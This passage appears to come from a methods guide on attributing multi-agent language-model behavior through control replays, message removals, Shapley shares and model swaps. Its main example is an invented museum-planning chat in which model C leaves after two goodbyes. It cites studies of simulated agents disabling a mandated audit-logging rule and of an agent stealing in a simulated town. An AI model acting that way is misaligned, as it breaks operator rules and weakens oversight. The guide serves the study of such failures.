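Generating a whole conversation takes much more computation than generating a single reply. In a 20-turn conversation with messages of 300 tokens, the models write 6,000 tokens and read 57,000, because each call includes everything so far. Resampling only the last turn takes 300 tokens of writing and 5,700 of reading. Short exchanges still need little computation, and Zhang and colleagues generated 940,000 of their two-reply exchanges in about 32 hours on one graphics processor. A simulated town needs far more, because each run covers the entire town for 15 days. By the earlier sample-size formula, telling a theft rate of 20 percent from one of 50 percent takes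 39 of these runs per line-up.

The investigator also loses control over which situations arise. If Gemini reaches the unguarded storeroom in 5 percent of runs, collecting 100 such moments takes about 2,000 runs. It is better to choose an outcome that can be measured in every run, such as whether the agent in Kade's slot steals anything within 15 days. The slot swap is the method for testing what Gemini would do at that particular storeroom.

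Changing the participant partway through is a compromise. If Gemini takes over Kade's slot on the morning of the theft and all the participants generate new turns from there, each run is shorter and the town is more likely to reach a similar situation than if Gemini had played from the first turn. The comparison then includes Gemini's effect on the others that day, but leaves out any part Claude played in the quarrels and shortages of the days before.

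## A worked attribution from transcript to verdict

The following example, including its numbers, is invented and uses most of these tests together. Three models, A, B and C, plan a museum exhibition in a shared chat. A says goodbye at turn 18 and B at turn 19. At turn 20, A posts the location of the finished plan without mentioning leaving again. At turn 21, C announces that it is leaving. An observer reads the transcript and concludes that C tends to quit.

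Real chats between models can end similarly. The post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes models talking freely with copies of themselves. In one type of conversation, farewells took up 30 to 50 percent of the turns, and in another, two farewell lines repeated for about the last dozen turns.

### Stating the claim

"C tends to quit" could mean any of these:

- C often leaves conversations (a propensity).
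- C often leaves once others have said goodbye (a susceptibility).
- C leaves where other models would stay (a difference between models).

The investigator decides to test all three and to compare rates in percentage points. A message counts as leaving if the model says it is ending its own part in the chat. "Goodbye, A" doesn't count, because it may only be a polite reply.

How often a model leaves a conversation also depends on how it can leave. In *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025), three open models continued real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models could leave by calling a tool, writing a set phrase or answering a question about whether to leave. They left between about 0.3 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. With the question method, 22 percent of one model's apparent departures were errors, often because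 the model treated the question as more text to translate or rephrase. C announced its departure in an ordinary message, so every replay has to give the model the same way to leave.

### Running the control replay

The investigator saves the history that C received before turn 21 and draws 50 new messages from C, at the original temperature. The recorded message isn't one of the 50. C leaves in 31 of them, or 62 percent. The Wilson interval is

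$$\frac{0.62+0.038\pm1.96\sqrt{0.00471+0.00038}}{1.077}=0.61\pm0.13,$$

or about 48 to 74 percent. The recorded departure was therefore an ordinary outcome for C at this point, and chance alone is a poor explanation.

The investigator then runs nine other conditions, mixing them in time with the control replays. Each has 50 samples.

| Model in C's slot | History | Leaves | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
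| C | Original | 31 | 62% | 48–74% |
| C | None | 0 | 0% | 0–7% |
| C | Self-play of equal length | 3 | 6% | 2–16% |
| C | Without A's goodbye | 29 | 58% | 44–71% |
| C | Without B's goodbye | 27 | 54% | 40–67% |
| C | Without both goodbyes | 6 | 12% | 6–24% |
| A | Original | 33 | 66% | 52–78% |
| D | Original | 28 | 56% | 42–69% |
| E | Original | 4 | 8% | 3–19% |
| E | Without both goodbyes | 1 | 2% | 0–10% |

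By the earlier sample-size formula, 50 runs per condition give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 62 to 34 percent. The test will often miss smaller differences in that range.

### Comparing the baselines

C never leaves when it has no history, but that result is almost useless because a model writing the first message of a chat has nobody to say goodbye to and no work to finish.

Self-play is a better baseline. Copies of C fill all three slots for 20 turns, and the investigator scores turn 21. C leaves in 6 percent of these conversations, which is 56 points lower than after the original history (95 percent interval 39 to 69). Something in that history therefore made C far more likely to leave.

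Other models wrote most of that history, and this alone may raise the rate of goodbyes, so it's too early to attribute them to the model. Ensign and colleagues found that models left more often after another model's replies, and estimated that this might have inflated their main results by up to a factor of four. They couldn't fully explain the increase. Imitation didn't seem to be enough, because the models that wrote those replies left much less often themselves.

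With both goodbyes removed, C leaves in only 12 percent of replays, even though A and B still wrote most of the history. That is 6 points higher than in self-play, with an interval from −6 to 18, so any general effect of the other models' writing is probably much smaller than 56 points.

### Removing one goodbye, then both

The investigator replaces A's and B's goodbyes with "Acknowledged", separately and then together. Replacing both lowers C's leaving rate by 50 points (interval 32 to 64). Replacing only A's lowers it by 4 points (−15 to 22), and replacing only B's lowers it by 8 points (−11 to 26), so someone who only tested them separately would probably report that neither goodbye mattered.

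The results make sense once we arrange them by which goodbyes remain:

| | B's goodbye removed | B's goodbye kept |
|---|---|---|
| A's goodbye removed | 12% | 58% |
| A's goodbye kept | 54% | 62% |

Either goodbye alone brings C most of the way back to its original rate, so the two goodbyes are redundant in the same way as the two warnings to Ana.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) uses two measures to recognize this pattern. A message's necessity is how much support for an action falls when the message is removed from the full history. Its sufficiency is how much support rises when it is the only message present. Messages with high sufficiency and low necessity are redundant. Chidichimo measures support in log-odds, but the same subtractions work with rates if we use the history without either goodbye as the baseline. A's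 goodbye has a necessity of 4 points and a sufficiency of 42, and B's has 8 and 46, so the two goodbyes are redundant.

Redundancy may be common when agents write their own messages. Chidichimo had agents configure a software deployment under a rule that audit logging must stay on. Of the 485 violations suitable for analysis, 61 percent depended on redundant messages. In those cases, the violation rate was still 93 percent after the single most necessary message was removed. Across all 485 cases, removing groups of messages that the method selected cut the rate from 98 to 9 percent. This was one simulated task, so the 61 percent figure may not apply to ordinary chats.

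Chidichimo also gives a rule for whether a replay confirms a prediction. A predicted reduction passes if the new rate is at most half the original and the two 95 percent intervals don't overlap. A predicted weak effect passes if at least half of the original rate remains. The original rate here is 62 percent, so the threshold is 31 percent. Removing both goodbyes passes as a reduction, and removing either one alone passes as a weak effect. But a fall from 62 to 32 percent would also pass as a weak effect, so the difference and its interval still need to be reported.

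The investigator has not yet run a sham removal and should do so by replacing two ordinary turns of similar length near the end of the chat. In Chidichimo's conversations with planted messages, removing the selected messages reduced violations from 93 to 6 percent, while removing the same number of random messages left them at 88 percent. Until then, the single removals offer some reassurance, because each disrupted the chat slightly and C still left more than half the time.

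A large drop also doesn't mean that the removed messages misled C. When Chidichimo applied the method to recorded games of Among Us, in which players vote on who is a secret impostor, removing the selected information reduced correct votes against impostors from 92 to 54 percent. C may have had a good reason to leave, since the plan was finished and both colleagues had said goodbye.

### Dividing the 50 points

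With only two turns, each goodbye's Shapley value is the average of its sufficiency and its necessity:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12\,[(0.54-0.12)+(0.62-0.58)]=0.23,$$

$$\phi_B=\tfrac12\,[(0.58-0.12)+(0.62-0.54)]=0.27.$$

The shares add up to 50 points, the full effect of both goodbyes. Adding the two sufficiencies would have given 88 points, and adding the two necessities 12.

B's share is larger, but the data don't show that B's goodbye mattered more. The difference between the shares equals the difference between the rates with only B's goodbye and only A's, which is 4 points with an interval from −15 to 23. For longer calculations, *Causal Agent Replay* draws new continuations each time a combination comes up, because reusing one estimate would make the shares look more certain than they are. With four histories, the investigator can calculate the uncertainty directly from the four rates.

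The shares also leave out the possibility that A's goodbye caused B's. Suppose B says goodbye 70 percent of the time after A has done so, and 20 percent of the time otherwise. If a message from B without a goodbye affects C no more than the placeholder does, and turn 20 stays the same, C's leaving rate would be

$$0.7\times62+0.3\times54=59.6\text{ percent}$$

with A's goodbye and

$$0.2\times58+0.8\times12=21.2\text{ percent}$$

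without it. The total effect of A's goodbye would then be about 38 points, although removing it from the recorded chat lowers the rate by only 4. Branching before turn 18 would give the real figure.

### Putting other models in C's slot

With the original history, A leaves in 66 percent of replays and D in 56 percent. D is the better comparison because it wrote none of the chat. The history includes A's own goodbye, so A may just be continuing its departure.

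D's rate is 6 points below C's, with an interval from −24 to 13, which is too wide to show that the two models leave equally often. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a stricter test for equality, in which the whole interval has to fit inside a margin chosen in advance (5 points in their planned experiment). The result supports only the claim that D also leaves often. The investigator didn't run A or D without the goodbyes, so we don't know whether the goodbyes cause them to leave.

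E leaves in only 8 percent of replays, 54 points less than C. This could mean that E almost never leaves a chat, or that goodbyes affect it less. Removing both goodbyes lowers E's rate to 2 percent, which completes the two-by-two table for C and E. The interaction is

$$(62-12)-(8-2)=44\text{ points}.$$

Applying the earlier interval formula to these two differences gives a range of about 23 to 61 points, so the goodbyes added many more departures for C than for E.

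Measured in percentage points, C is more susceptible than E to these goodbyes. The investigator had already chosen that scale, which suits a question about how many extra departures to expect. The difference nearly disappears if we compare ratios, since the goodbyes multiplied C's rate by about 5 and E's by 4. E's ratio is very uncertain because E had only one departure without the goodbyes.

E may also have stayed because it recognized that it hadn't written C's earlier turns. Replaying E and C with those turns attributed to another participant would test this.

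### The verdict

The goodbyes raised C's rate of leaving this chat from 12 to 62 percent, and either one alone had most of that effect. A and D also leave often from the same slot, so leaving at this point doesn't set C apart from other models in general. C differs from E, which the goodbyes hardly affect.

C showed no general tendency to quit. It left in 6 percent of self-play conversations and 12 percent of replays without the goodbyes. The investigator has replayed only one shared chat, however, so C may quit more often elsewhere. The observer was right that C's departure wasn't due to chance, but mistook a response to the goodbyes for a general habit.

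### Two results that would reverse the verdict

Suppose C had left in 29 of the 50 replays with both goodbyes removed, rather than 6, and in 30 of the 50 self-play conversations, rather than 3. Removing the goodbyes would then lower C's rate by only 4 points, and C would leave about as often with no other model present. The observer would have been right that C tends to quit, at least in conversations of about this length. But A and D might well have the same tendency, so these results wouldn't show that it is peculiar to C.

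That conclusion requires both changes. If only the result without the goodbyes changed, the cause could be something else in the shared chat, such as the finished plan. If only the self-play result changed, C would often leave its own conversations, but its exit from this one would still depend on the goodbyes. The copies in self-play might be saying goodbye to each other, as in the farewell loops described earlier, so the investigator would need to check whether the copy in C's slot usually left first or followed another copy.

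### Replaying other conversations

The verdict covers one chat, and goodbyes may be especially effective there, for instance because the work had just ended.

To test this, the investigator could take 20 separate chats, chosen without looking at how they end, and stop each at turn 20. C would continue each chat ten times with two added goodbyes and ten times with two neutral messages instead. Each chat gives one difference in how often C leaves, and the average of the 20 differences estimates C's susceptibility in chats of that kind. The runs with neutral messages estimate how often C leaves such chats when nobody has said goodbye.

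Suppose the true effect of the goodbyes varies between chats with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the average rates resemble those in this case. The average effect would then have a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2+0.034}{20}}=0.07,$$

or 7 points, where 0.034 is the sampling variance from ten runs per condition. If the effect is large in chats where the work is finished and small in the others, the verdict should say so. Running E on the same 20 chats would show whether its difference from C holds beyond the museum plan.

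### What each pattern supports

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The behavior is common in control replays | It was an ordinary outcome for this model on this history |
| The behavior is almost absent from control replays | It was a rare draw, or the reconstruction is incomplete |
| Common on the shared history, rare in self-play | Something about the shared history matters |
| Common in both | The model needs no other model to behave this way |
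| Removing either turn does little, removing both does a lot | Either turn is largely sufficient |
| Removing either turn does as much as removing both | The effect needs both turns together |
| No removal changes the rate, in a test able to detect a change | The tested turns have little direct effect, and the cause lies elsewhere |
| Other models behave the same way in the slot | The behavior isn't peculiar to the original model |
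| Other models rarely do, on this history alone | The models differ here, in propensity, susceptibility or both |
| An edit changes one model's rate more than another's | The models differ in susceptibility, on the stated scale |
| The result recurs across separately chosen conversations | A general claim about conversations of that kind |

### What a report should state

Few published studies give enough information to check such a verdict. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two AI coders classify 41 papers on why agents fail, working from summaries. One coder found one paper that restored an agent to a point partway through its run and let it continue from there, and the other found three. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also examined methods that do rerun agents. None reported a measurement of how closely the replay matched the original run, though their claims required one.

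A report of a replay test should state:

- The claim, the scoring rule and the scale, and whether the scorer knew the conditions.
- How the investigator found the conversation, and why the branch point is where it is.
- The exact models, settings and dates, and the full text each model received, including any reasoning left out.
- How closely control replays match the original run, and what mismatch the investigator had decided in advance to accept.
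- The wording of every edit, and any later turn that still refers to the removed text.
- Whether each effect is direct or total.
- The count and sample size for every condition, including those that changed nothing, and the number of separate conversations.
- The interval formula as well as its name. Names can mislead, since a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, used to call the Wilson method "Agresti-Coull".
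- All four rates behind any interaction. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes a layout that shows separate and joint effects, so that readers can judge an interaction on either scale.
- The result of a sham edit, and evidence that the test could have detected an effect.
- Any condition or analysis added after the first results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp, for example, disclose that they added two conditions to their snapshot experiment after seeing some of its results.
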